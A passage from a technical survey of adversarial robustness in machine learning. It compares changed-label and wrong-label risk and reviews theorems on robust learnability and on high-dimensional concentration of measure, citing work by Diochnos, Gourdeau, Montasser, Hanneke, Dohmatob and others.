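The corrupted-instance definition corresponds to changed-label risk, and the error-region definition corresponds to wrong-label risk. Local robustness rules out prediction change, which does not involve true labels. The boundary argument proves that prediction change is unavoidable.

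The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree if the model labels every base point correctly. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if no change within the radius alters the true label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. When both conditions hold, all three definitions coincide, as is roughly the case for a clear photograph of a dog and a change too faint to see. But truth proximity cannot hold at every point of a connected domain, because the boundary argument applies to the true labeling function c as much as to any model.

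Diochnos and colleagues measured the difference on rules that output "yes" only if certain bits in a string of 100 are all 1. Their learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example contradicts it. When the true rule used 20 or more bits, "yes" examples were so rare that the training data almost always contained none, and the algorithm kept requiring all 100 bits. The resulting model outputs "no" for practically every input. Changing its output takes about 50 bit flips on average, so it looks very robust. But if the true rule uses 20 bits, about 10 flips are enough to make "yes" the right answer while the model still outputs "no".

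When the true rule used eight bits or fewer, the algorithm learned it exactly. The learned model then gives the right answer however many bits are flipped, but for an eight-bit rule, about four flips change that answer. By the prediction-change measure, the perfect model is far less robust than the nearly useless one. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition and use it for their bound on robustness in high dimensions.

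Later work added narrower definitions. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) includes one that counts a wrong answer only if the change to the input leaves the true label the same. Under it, the true rule and the midway model in the table both have zero risk, so it doesn't penalise correct changes of answer, but it also doesn't count the midway model's mistake. Another definition in the paper counts only changes that somebody has a reason to make. For example, a refused loan applicant may alter the form, but an approved one has no reason to.

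### Inputs without a true label

Wrong-label risk is harder to measure in practice than changed-label risk, because it depends on the true labels of points that nobody has labelled, while changed-label risk needs only the labels already in the dataset. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives this as a reason why most studies check whether the model keeps the base point's correct label. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer wrong-label risk but acknowledge that measuring it may require asking for the labels of new points. In a later thesis, Gourdeau says that the choice should depend on the problem.

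To check whether a network's answer is right, a verifier also needs a formula for the right answer. The network is already a formula, but nobody has written one that determines whether an image shows a 3. The aircraft networks are an exception, because their designers wrote down the right advice for whole regions of the input space. A proof about such a region rules out wrong answers, whether or not the network's answer changes within it.

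For most of feature space, though, it is unclear whether a true label exists. If c must assign one of the ten digits to an image of random static, any choice is arbitrary. If the true label is "none of these", a digit classifier without that option is wrong whatever it answers. Almost all of feature space looks like static, so such a classifier would be wrong almost everywhere, and moving its boundaries would not help.

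Networks do give confident answers to such images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned a chosen class with more than 90% probability. For small colour images with 3,072 values each, the results varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The figure is high partly because the starting points were random and small adjustments left them mostly intact. Still, it shows that small changes to random noise are enough to produce a confident label, and Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign classes to vastly more images than people would.

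An image halfway between two digits raises a different problem, because people may well agree that it is a digit but disagree about which one. If a 3 gradually fades into an 8, c has to stop being 3 somewhere, and nobody can say where. The halfway image may also be neither a 3 nor an 8. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) asked people to label blends of two images, and they often gave some probability to classes that were in neither original. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used images designed to make models disagree. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so the "true label" of such an image is at best a majority opinion. Seventeen robust classifiers agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time.

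Such cases matter because models tend to fail on them. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) found that the inputs that leading models misclassify have much more uncertain labels than randomly chosen inputs.

When inputs are unconstrained, a guarantee that rules out wrong answers needs a right answer for every point in feature space, including static. Constraining the inputs can exclude points that have no right answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines adversarial points to exclude any perturbed point outside the input domain, because the classifier doesn't have to give an answer there. In the lender's case, if a rule excludes 19-year-olds with twenty years of experience, nobody has to decide whether such a person deserves a loan.

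This works less well for images, because deciding whether a picture shows a digit at all is itself a recognition problem. It also doesn't settle borderline cases. People write digits that could be a 1 or a 7, so a rule that excluded such digits would exclude possible inputs.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead uses an ideal predictor as its standard, which gives each input its most likely label. A model has to keep its answer constant around an input only as far as the ideal predictor does. The required radius shrinks near a true boundary, so the ideal predictor incurs no extra penalty for changing its answer there. But finding that predictor requires knowing the data distribution, so nobody can compute the measure directly from a sample.

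### Keeping an answer that should change

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the true label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance and show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training for robustness can cause it. They label images such as static "garbage" and exclude them from their definition.

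The experiment used images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the test image towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of images at a radius of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. The hand edits succeeded on 88% at 0.4.

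Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's images at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct and limits changed-label risk, but people no longer saw the original digit in many of these images, so the model's unchanged answer was wrong.

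Robust training made this failure more common. When the program's images at radius 0.3 changed people's answers, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. The set of images was small, but the pattern also held across models trained at a range of radii.

This may seem to conflict with *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which argues that robustness and accuracy are compatible on standard image datasets. The paper proves that if different classes are at least twice the radius apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has a changed-label risk of zero. In the handwritten digits, training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the radius of 0.3. If that gap holds for the whole distribution, perfect robustness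 is possible at that radius.

Both results can be true because the gap between the classes contains images that people can read, though none from the dataset. A classifier with zero changed-label risk at 0.3 would have to keep the old label on the 21% of images that people relabelled, and those answers would be wrong.

A radius of 0.3 is large, almost a third of the brightness scale. In the dataset of small colour photographs, the usual radius is 8/255, about 3% of the scale, and the classes are nearly seven times that distance apart. Even at this radius, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks can change an image's correct label. They attacked a highly robust model and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those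 images, and the team judged that 727 of them no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, most of the human labellers gave the same "wrong" answer as the network.

The benchmark had counted all 727 images as failures of the model. Excluding them raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three labellers from the research team are too few to establish an exact figure. They also misread some of the unaltered photographs, so a few of the 727 may have been unclear before they were altered. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases at the same radius, including an image of a house that became an image of a road. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the model's new answer.

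*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a network's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether resisting small changes helps a model to notice large ones. Language models can fail in a similar way. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 difficult mathematics problems and found that models of the time often applied a memorised method without checking whether it still suited the problem.

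With artificial data, researchers can tell exactly when the right answer changes. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network, partly by their connections. They generated graphs from known probabilities, so they could calculate each node's most likely class before and after adding or removing connections. For most nodes, many of the changes that researchers usually treat as harmless altered the most likely class. Every neural network they tested kept its old answer for some nodes after the most likely class had changed, so part of what earlier studies had measured as robustness was error.

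Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a node newly added to a graph, accuracy and robustness need not conflict if robustness requires a model to keep its answer only while the most likely class stays the same. The classifier that always picks the most likely class is optimal for both, but building it requires knowing the probabilities that generated the graph.

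## Learning a robust classifier without knowing the input distribution

If every input has a true label, the true labeling function c has zero wrong-label risk, but a learner has to find c, or something close to it, from examples. Learning theory can guarantee ordinary accuracy whatever the distribution of inputs. For robustness, such a guarantee does not hold under wrong-label risk, but a weaker form of it holds under changed-label risk.

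### Accuracy for any distribution

The standard theory is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown distribution D produces inputs, and an unknown function c from a known class labels them. The learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently, and must return a model whose error rate on new inputs from D is at most η. It may fail with a small probability δ, because a sample can be unrepresentative. The guarantee is distribution-free if the same m is large enough for every D.

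For a class of N functions, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the learner returns any function in the class that fits all m examples. A function with an error rate above η fits one random example with probability below 1 − η, and fits all m with probability below (1 − η)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ηm). The chance that any such bad function fits the whole sample is therefore at most N e^(−ηm). This is no more than δ if

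m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / η.

The formula for the number of examples needed does not depend on the input distribution. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ monotone conjunctions on strings of 100 bits, which are rules that output "yes" only if certain bits are all 1, but about 1,480 examples are enough for an error rate of 5% with 99% confidence.

The guarantee holds because the training examples and the test inputs come from the same distribution, D. The learner may have no examples from a region where D has low probability, but test inputs rarely fall there either, so mistakes in that region add little to the overall error. An attacker can move test inputs into regions where the learner has no examples, and the test inputs then no longer follow D.

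### One flipped bit

Gourdeau and colleagues study wrong-label risk for strings of n bits when an attacker can flip just one bit. They prove that trivial classes are the only ones a learner can robustly learn for every distribution from a number of examples polynomial in n, 1/η and 1/δ. A trivial class has at most two functions, and if it has two, they disagree on every input, so a single example shows which is right.

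The simplest case uses dictators, which are functions that return one fixed bit of the input. The dictator c₁ returns the first bit, and c₂ returns the second. In the chosen distribution, these two bits are always equal, and all other bits are independent coin tosses.

| First two bits | How often they occur | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | half the time | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | half the time | 1 | 1 |
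| 10 | never | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | never | 0 | 1 |

The proof has four steps:

1. Toss a fair coin to decide whether c₁ or c₂ is the true function, then give the learner as many examples as it wants. Both functions label every example identically, so the examples contain no information about the coin.
2. At test time, flipping either of the first two bits produces 10 or 01, where c₁ and c₂ disagree. This works for every input, so the wrong-label risk of c₁ measured against c₂ is 1.
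3. The learner's model must give some answer at the flipped input. With only two labels, that answer is wrong for one of the two functions. The model's risk against c₁ and its risk against c₂ therefore add up to at least 1.
4. The average of the two risks is at least 1/2. Since the coin is fair and the learner knows nothing about it, its expected risk is at least 1/2.

So for at least one of the two dictators, the learner's expected risk is at least 1/2, no matter how many examples or how much computing power it has. Its ordinary accuracy can still be perfect, because both dictators classify every input from D correctly. The learner's best option is to guess one of the two dictators. If it returns c₁, its risk is 0 or 1, depending on the coin. A model that answers 0 at both 10 and 01 does worse. It is wrong at one of them whichever function is true, and every input from D is one flip away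 from both, so its risk is always 1.

The same idea works for any non-trivial class. Such a class has two functions that agree on one string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, as in the boundary argument for categorical features, we reach a string z where the functions agree that is one bit away from a string where they disagree. If the distribution always produces z, the learner can only guess which of the two functions is the target.

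For the general theorem, Gourdeau and colleagues use a less extreme distribution. Every string has a positive probability, but each bit that matters to the two functions differs from z so rarely that a sample of polynomial size may well contain no string on which the functions disagree. A much larger sample would eventually contain one. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on impossible inputs, so excluding them from the input domain would not avoid it.

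Excluding impossible inputs would solve the dictator example, though, because flipping just one of the first two bits breaks the rule that they are equal. Gourdeau discusses data that records the same feature twice, and suggests that it may be unfair to expect a good answer when the two copies differ. A loan form that asks for both age and date of birth is similar, but expecting a good answer is fair if contradictory forms can reach the model.

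### Distributions without sharp drops

One way to restore learning is to assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities. A distribution on bit strings is log-Lipschitz with constant α if, for any two strings that differ in one bit, neither is more than α times as likely as the other. With α = 1, all strings are equally likely. If the bits are independent and α = 3, each bit may be 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. The bits may also depend on one another to a limited extent. The dictator distribution is not log-Lipschitz for any α, because it produces strings that start with 00 but never their neighbours that start with 10.

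Under this assumption, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable if the radius, here the number of bits the attacker may flip, grows no faster than log n. They use the algorithm that Diochnos and colleagues tested, which starts with every possible requirement and drops those that the examples contradict. They handle short and long conjunctions separately in the proof.

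If the true rule uses few bits, the algorithm finds it exactly, and no attacker can then make it wrong. When all strings are equally likely and the rule uses l bits, the proof needs a sample of

m ≥ 2^(l+1) (ln n + ln(1/δ)).

For 100-bit strings and 99% confidence, that is about 590 examples for a five-bit rule and 19 million for a 20-bit rule.

If the rule is long, the algorithm will probably not find it, but this matters little against a weak attacker. The learned rule always includes every requirement of the true one, so it can only err by outputting "no" when the right answer is "yes". With a 20-bit rule, an attacker with three flips can make "yes" the right answer only if at least 17 of the relevant bits are already 1, which happens for 0.13% of random strings. With ten flips, the attacker succeeds for 59% of them.

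For this reason the result doesn't extend to larger radii. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if the radius grows faster than log n, no learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions from a polynomial number of examples, even when all strings are equally likely. They take two conjunctions of equal length that share no bits, and let the attacker flip half as many bits as each conjunction uses. If the conjunctions are long enough, the sample will probably contain no "yes" example for either, so the learner again has to guess which one is true. But for nearly half of all strings, the attacker can make one conjunction output "yes" while the other still outputs "no".

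In a later thesis, Gourdeau shows that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as 2^(κε), where ε is the radius and κ is any constant below 2. If ε is log₂ n, this bound is n^κ, which is polynomial, but if ε is √n, it outgrows every polynomial. The bound holds for monotone conjunctions and any class that contains them, such as linear classifiers.

Parity functions are easier to learn robustly than long conjunctions, even though flipping any relevant bit changes a parity function's answer. The thesis proves that under log-Lipschitz distributions a learner can resist any number of flips, because ordinary examples are enough to identify the parity function exactly. A long conjunction changes its answer far less often, but a learner can find out almost nothing about it from ordinary examples.

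The log-Lipschitz assumption is strong for real data. Under it, if one string had probability zero, so would its neighbours, then their neighbours, and eventually every string. Data that obeys a strict rule, for example that no 19-year-old has worked for twenty years, gives some strings probability zero, so it cannot be log-Lipschitz.

### Asking about nearby inputs

Another remedy is to let the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses. If it could query any string, it could learn a monotone conjunction exactly by starting with the string of all ones and switching off one bit at a time. But an arbitrary input may have no sensible label. Baum and Lang reported in 1992 that when a learning algorithm chose its own images of handwritten characters to query, people often found them meaningless. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*,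 therefore studied queries restricted to inputs near the training examples.

In the simplest kind of question, the learner asks for the true label of one nearby input. This would solve the dictator example, since the label of a string that starts with 10 shows which dictator is true. But it doesn't raise the log n limit for conjunctions. Even when all strings are equally likely, the combined number of examples and questions must grow exponentially with the radius. The string of all ones doesn't help here, because a typical 100-bit string is about 50 flips away from it.

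The local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits its current model and one training example. The reply either confirms that the model agrees with c at every point within a query radius λ of that example, or gives a point where they disagree.

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that even this fails if λ is smaller than the attacker's radius. Suppose the attacker can flip three bits, queries can reach only strings within two flips, and D always produces the string of all zeros. One candidate function outputs "yes" if the first three bits are 1, and the other does so if the first four are. Both output "no" on every string within two flips of all zeros, so no query can tell them apart. If the attacker sets the first three bits to 1, the candidates disagree, and the learner's expected risk is at least 1/2.

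If the two radii are equal, the learner can check each training example against every change the attacker could make to it, and correct its model until no counterexample remains. The counting proof for ordinary learning then holds for every distribution, with "wrong" replaced by "wrong somewhere within the radius".

The method is also fast for conjunctions, which may require some bits to be 1 and others to be 0. The first model requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, so it always outputs "no". Each counterexample removes at least one requirement, and examples that have already passed still pass after requirements are removed. For strings of 100 bits, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, the bounds are about 2,290 examples and at most 2,490 queries, for any distribution and radius.

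Equal radii don't guarantee success for every class. The general bound on queries is the number of examples times the class's Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes even the best learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time in the worst order. This dimension is infinite even for a single threshold on the number line, because the next example can always fall in the gap where the threshold might still be. For linear classifiers on n real-valued features, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that on the order of n³ examples are enough if distance is Euclidean, but they bound the number of queries only by also restricting the attacker's numerical precision.

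Answering the queries also requires knowing the true label everywhere in a ball. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that an attack program could answer them imperfectly, much as adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data. Adversarial training usually assumes that each altered input keeps its original label, which amounts to switching to changed-label risk.

### When nearby inputs keep the original label

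Under changed-label risk, many classes of functions can be learned robustly without knowing the input distribution. The relevant measure of a class is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For ordinary accuracy, a class is learnable for every distribution exactly when d is finite.

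In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove that a finite d is also enough for robust learning under changed-label risk. Their result holds for every distribution and every set of permitted changes, as long as the learner knows which changes are permitted. The learner's changed-label risk will be close to that of the best function in the class, whether or not that function's risk is zero.

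"Improperly" in the title means that the learner may return a model from outside the class. Montasser and colleagues construct a class with d = 1 that no learner can robustly learn if it has to return a member. The construction starts with a set of base points that all have the same true label. Each function in the class labels the base points correctly but gives the other label at spots near some of them, and no two functions share a spot. A finite sample contains only some of the base points that matter, so the learner cannot pick a member whose spots avoid the rest. A majority vote among three members has no such spots, because at most one member is wrong at any point.

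The 2019 bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with d, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential. That paper studied an easier problem, in which the learner only has to match the best function at a slightly larger radius.

In 2026, two papers removed the exponential. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that if some function in the class has zero risk, a number of examples of order

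(d + ln(1/δ)) / η

is enough, whatever the permitted changes. Ordinary learning needs the same number, up to a constant factor. Omar Montasser had proved this case slightly earlier and by a different method, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026). Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate when no function in the class has zero risk.

The method trains one model on every possible subset of the examples, choosing a function from the class that makes the fewest robust errors on that subset. At each input, the models vote. The risk bound assumes that some function in the class has zero risk. The proof leaves out one example at a time and counts the examples on which the vote of the models trained without them fails. Each failure happens at a perturbed point where at least half of the models trained without that example are wrong. Every model trained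 with the example is right at that point, so any model that is wrong there must have been trained without it. Many failures would therefore require the models to produce a huge number of different error patterns. A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number, so there are at most 60d failures, however large the sample. For d = 10 and 12,000 examples, this gives an expected risk of at most 5%.

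The result that robustness requires no extra examples concerns the worst case over distributions. For particular distributions, robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and others about data from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in n dimensions. Ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples however large n is, while robust learning needs a number that grows almost as fast as the square root of n. The two results are consistent because the worst-case bound for linear classifiers grows with n even for ordinary learning.

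Learning can also require a lot of computation. There are 2ᵐ subsets of m examples. A random selection of them is enough, but the number of models required can still be exponential in d. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, Montasser proves that for some classes no method that uses the training routine as a black box can avoid this.

Gourdeau and colleagues give a simple argument that robust learning can be computationally hard even when ordinary learning is easy. They start with any problem that is too hard to learn in a reasonable time, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times, and add the correct label as a final bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the final bit. An attacker who can flip k bits can change that bit but not the majority in any block of copies, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. The argument holds under both changed-label and wrong-label risk.

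### Why the results are compatible

Both theorems cover every distribution and allow the learner to return a model from outside the class, but they differ in what the learner can infer from a training example. Under changed-label risk, one labelled example fixes the required answer at every point within the radius, so the learner can find its own mistakes there without asking for more labels. The same example fixes the answer only at the base point under wrong-label risk. Gourdeau makes this comparison, noting that Montasser and colleagues' method expands each example into a ball of labelled points, which would require knowledge from outside the sample under wrong-label risk.

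The positive theorem doesn't help in the dictator example either. It guarantees a model nearly as good as the best function in the class, but every dictator has a changed-label risk of 1, because the attacker can always flip the bit it reads. The lowest possible risk for any model, inside or outside the class, is 1/2. Strings that start with 00 must keep the answer 0 when one bit flips, and strings that start with 11 must keep the answer 1, but both can turn into strings that start with 10 or 01, so no model can satisfy both requirements.

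The promise is meaningful when the true label never changes within the radius of any input that D produces, a condition Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. The true function then has a changed-label risk of zero, so if it belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, the learner can get close to zero too. Truth proximity also makes the two risks equal, so the learner's wrong-label risk is low as well. In Gourdeau and colleagues' impossibility proof, the two candidate functions agree at z and disagree one flip away, so one of them must change its label between those two inputs and violate truth proximity.

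Robust learning in both senses is therefore possible for every distribution whose inputs lie further than the radius from the true boundary. Gourdeau considers such a gap generally plausible for small colour photographs of things like boats and dogs, but not for handwritten digits. The attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues relabelled show that the gap is only approximate even for the photographs.

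## High-dimensional data: when errors lie near most inputs and when they do not

Robust learning is possible when the gap between classes is wide enough, but some distributions cannot have such a gap. In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved that if data has many features and is spread out evenly enough, almost every input lies close to an error or to a change of label. The boundary argument shows only that one such input exists. The theorems depend on the distribution they assume, because it determines what counts as "almost every input".

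### Random bit strings

In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that is not tiny. This property is called concentration of measure. For example, the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. In 99% of sequences, changing at most 130 of the 10,000 tosses would give exactly 5,000 heads. For n tosses, the standard deviation is √n/2, which shrinks relative to n as n grows.

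The distance to a model's errors behaves in the same way. Suppose that every n-bit string is equally likely and that a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of them. Let h(x) be the smallest number of flips that turns x into a string the classifier gets wrong, and let m be the average of h. Flipping one bit changes h by at most 1. For any such function of independent bits, the method of bounded differences gives

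Pr[h ≤ m − t] ≤ e^(−2t²/n) and Pr[h ≥ m + t] ≤ e^(−2t²/n).

Two steps then give the result:

1. On the classifier's errors, h is 0. Setting t = m in the left-hand inequality gives μ ≤ e^(−2m²/n), so m is at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2).
2. Setting t = √(n ln 2/2) in the right-hand inequality shows that at least half of all strings have an h below m + √(n ln 2/2).

For n = 10,000 and μ = 0.01, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 152 flips, and half of all strings lie within about 211 flips of an error. Even 211 flips change only about 2% of the bits, while two random strings differ in about half of them.

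The constant 211 is larger than necessary. Diochnos and colleagues use a theorem from the 1960s, which shows that among sets of a given size, balls have the fewest strings near them. The classifier whose errors are hardest to reach is therefore wrong on exactly the strings with the fewest ones. With 10,000 bits, the lowest 1% of strings have at most about 4,884 ones, so a string with 5,000 ones needs about 116 flips to reach an error. Diochnos and colleagues put the limit for large n at 1.17√n flips, or 117 here, and prove a limit of 1.52√n for every n. Reaching an error from 99% of strings takes twice as many flips as reaching one from half of them. With a million bits, 1,170 flips, or 0.12% of the bits, are enough to reach an error from half of all strings.

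Random flips are much less dangerous. Flipping 117 randomly chosen bits of a typical string changes its number of ones by only about 11, because most of the changes cancel out. The attacker succeeds by making every flip in the same direction.

This bound concerns wrong-label risk, so it does not constrain a classifier with no errors. The same geometry also limits how much an input can be changed before the classifier's answer changes. If a classifier answers 0 on half of all 10,000-bit strings and 1 on the other half, at least 98% of strings lie within about 117 bit flips of a string with the other answer, even if every answer is right.

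### The same feature space with different data

Now suppose that only two 10,000-bit strings ever occur, all zeros and all ones, each half the time. A classifier that returns the more common bit gets both right, even after any 4,999 bits are flipped, because the other 5,001 keep their original value. Those 4,999 flips are more than 40 times as many as it takes to cause an error on most uniformly random strings.

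The feature space and the classifier's decision boundary are the same in both cases. With unconstrained inputs, the classifier fails at strings with about 5,000 ones, as the boundary argument requires. Nearly all strings drawn from the uniform distribution have about 5,000 ones, but neither string in the two-string distribution does. The hypercube theorem therefore needs an assumption about the distribution of base points, but not about the perturbed points, which may be any strings.

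Papers use "concentrated" in two nearly opposite senses. A distribution with concentration of measure is spread out so that every sizeable set is close to almost all inputs, which is bad for robustness. Other papers call a distribution concentrated if it puts most of its probability into a small part of feature space, which can be good for robustness. The two-string distribution is concentrated only in the second sense, because each string has probability 1/2 and the two are 10,000 flips apart.

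The choice of distance also matters. If an attacker may instead change every bit by up to 0.3, a classifier can round each value back to 0 or 1 and recover the original string, whatever the distribution.

### Other distributions with the same property

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which a model must decide which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. They prove that if the model is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.1, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

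They then trained an ordinary network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. An attack that could move points only along their own sphere, so that the true label never changed, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. In high dimensions, errors too rare to show up in testing can still be close to almost every input.

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extended the argument to a large family of distributions. The assumption is a transport inequality, which limits how far one must move probability to turn the distribution D of one class into another distribution ν. The root-mean-square distance may be at most

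σ √(2 KL(ν‖D)),

where σ is the noise level of the class and KL, the relative entropy, measures how much ν differs from D. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy it. Let ν be D restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If these make up a fraction μ of the class, the relative entropy is ln(1/μ). One can therefore pair typical inputs with errors that are, on average, no more than σ√(2 ln(1/μ)) away. For an error rate of 1%, this is about 3σ, however many features there are.

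Dohmatob also states a version for l∞, in which the critical change is smaller by a factor of √n. This version fails, for example, when the data has 10,000 independent Gaussian features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is wrong whenever the first feature exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. The formula gives a critical change of 0.03 per feature, but an input whose first feature is 0 must change by 2.33 to reach an error. Prescott, Zhang and Evans later proved in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) that for such data under l∞ distance, errors that depend on a single feature are the hardest to reach.

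Two other theorems limit how far an input can move before the classifier's answer changes, so they also apply to classifiers that make no errors on the data.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generative model produces the images. It draws d independent Gaussian numbers and turns them into an image with a smooth function, one that moves the image by at most L times the distance moved by the d numbers. If no label covers more than half of the images, then for every classifier the share of images within distance η of a different label is at least

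1 − √(π/2) e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If images are scaled to have the same average length as the d numbers, a typical image has length √d. When L is 1 and d is 10,000, that length is 100, so a change of size 2L is only 2% of it. A smooth function cannot produce only the all-zeros and all-ones strings, because it would have to jump from one to the other.

Fawzi and colleagues also compare attacks that may produce any image with attacks restricted to images the generator can produce. Any classifier can be modified to replace each input with the nearest image from the generator before classifying it. If an attacker moves an image by r, the replacement is at most 2r from the original image. So if the original classifier resists restricted changes of up to size s, the modified one resists any change of up to s/2. The same factor of two appears in the five-point example, where the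 safe radius is 0.3 if perturbed inputs must avoid the gap between the classes, and 0.15 if they may land in the gap and the threshold is midway across it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume instead that no class is too dense anywhere. Their inputs fill a cube in which each feature runs from 0 to 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of the class compared with a uniform distribution. A random input from this class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

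1 − U e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is uniform, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%. For small colour images with 3,072 values, the diagonal of the cube is about 55, so a distance of 1 is small by comparison.

Real classes are far from uniformly distributed. If every image in a class had all 3,072 colour values in the lower half of their range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. By comparison, a perturbation within the usual l∞ radius of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.7.

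| Theorem | Assumption about inputs | Conclusion | Covers classifiers without errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diochnos and colleagues | All n-bit strings equally likely | About 1.17√n flips raise an error rate of 1% to 50% | No |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two spheres in n dimensions | At a fixed error rate, the average distance to an error shrinks like 1/√n | No |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies a transport inequality with noise level σ | At an error rate of 1%, errors lie about 3σ away on average | No |
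| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function of d Gaussian numbers | At least 83% of inputs lie within 2L of another label | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has a limited density in the cube | Most inputs in some class are wrong or near another label | Yes |

Shafahi and colleagues show that images with more pixels are not necessarily easier to attack. They enlarge each handwritten digit by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies all Euclidean distances between digits by b, and they prove that the best achievable radius also grows by a factor of exactly b. Relative to the image's Euclidean length, this radius stays the same, because the enlarged digits fill a much smaller share of their feature space.

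Shafahi and colleagues also compared images of digits, enlarged to 3,136 pixels, with small colour photographs of 3,072 values. Despite the similar number of features, the photograph classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without robust training. They suspect that the greater variety of the photographs partly explains this. They call the question in their title, whether adversarial examples are inevitable, ill-posed because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

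### Data that fills a small volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier requires data concentrated in a small part of feature space rather than spread evenly through it. Their result holds for changed-label risk and Euclidean distance.

They scale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier has a changed-label risk of at most δ at radius ε. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of the inputs lies in a set whose volume is at most

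C e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label. The set consists of the points that are safe from attack, which lie more than ε inside the region. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface, so removing a layer of thickness ε leaves very little. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the remaining share is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

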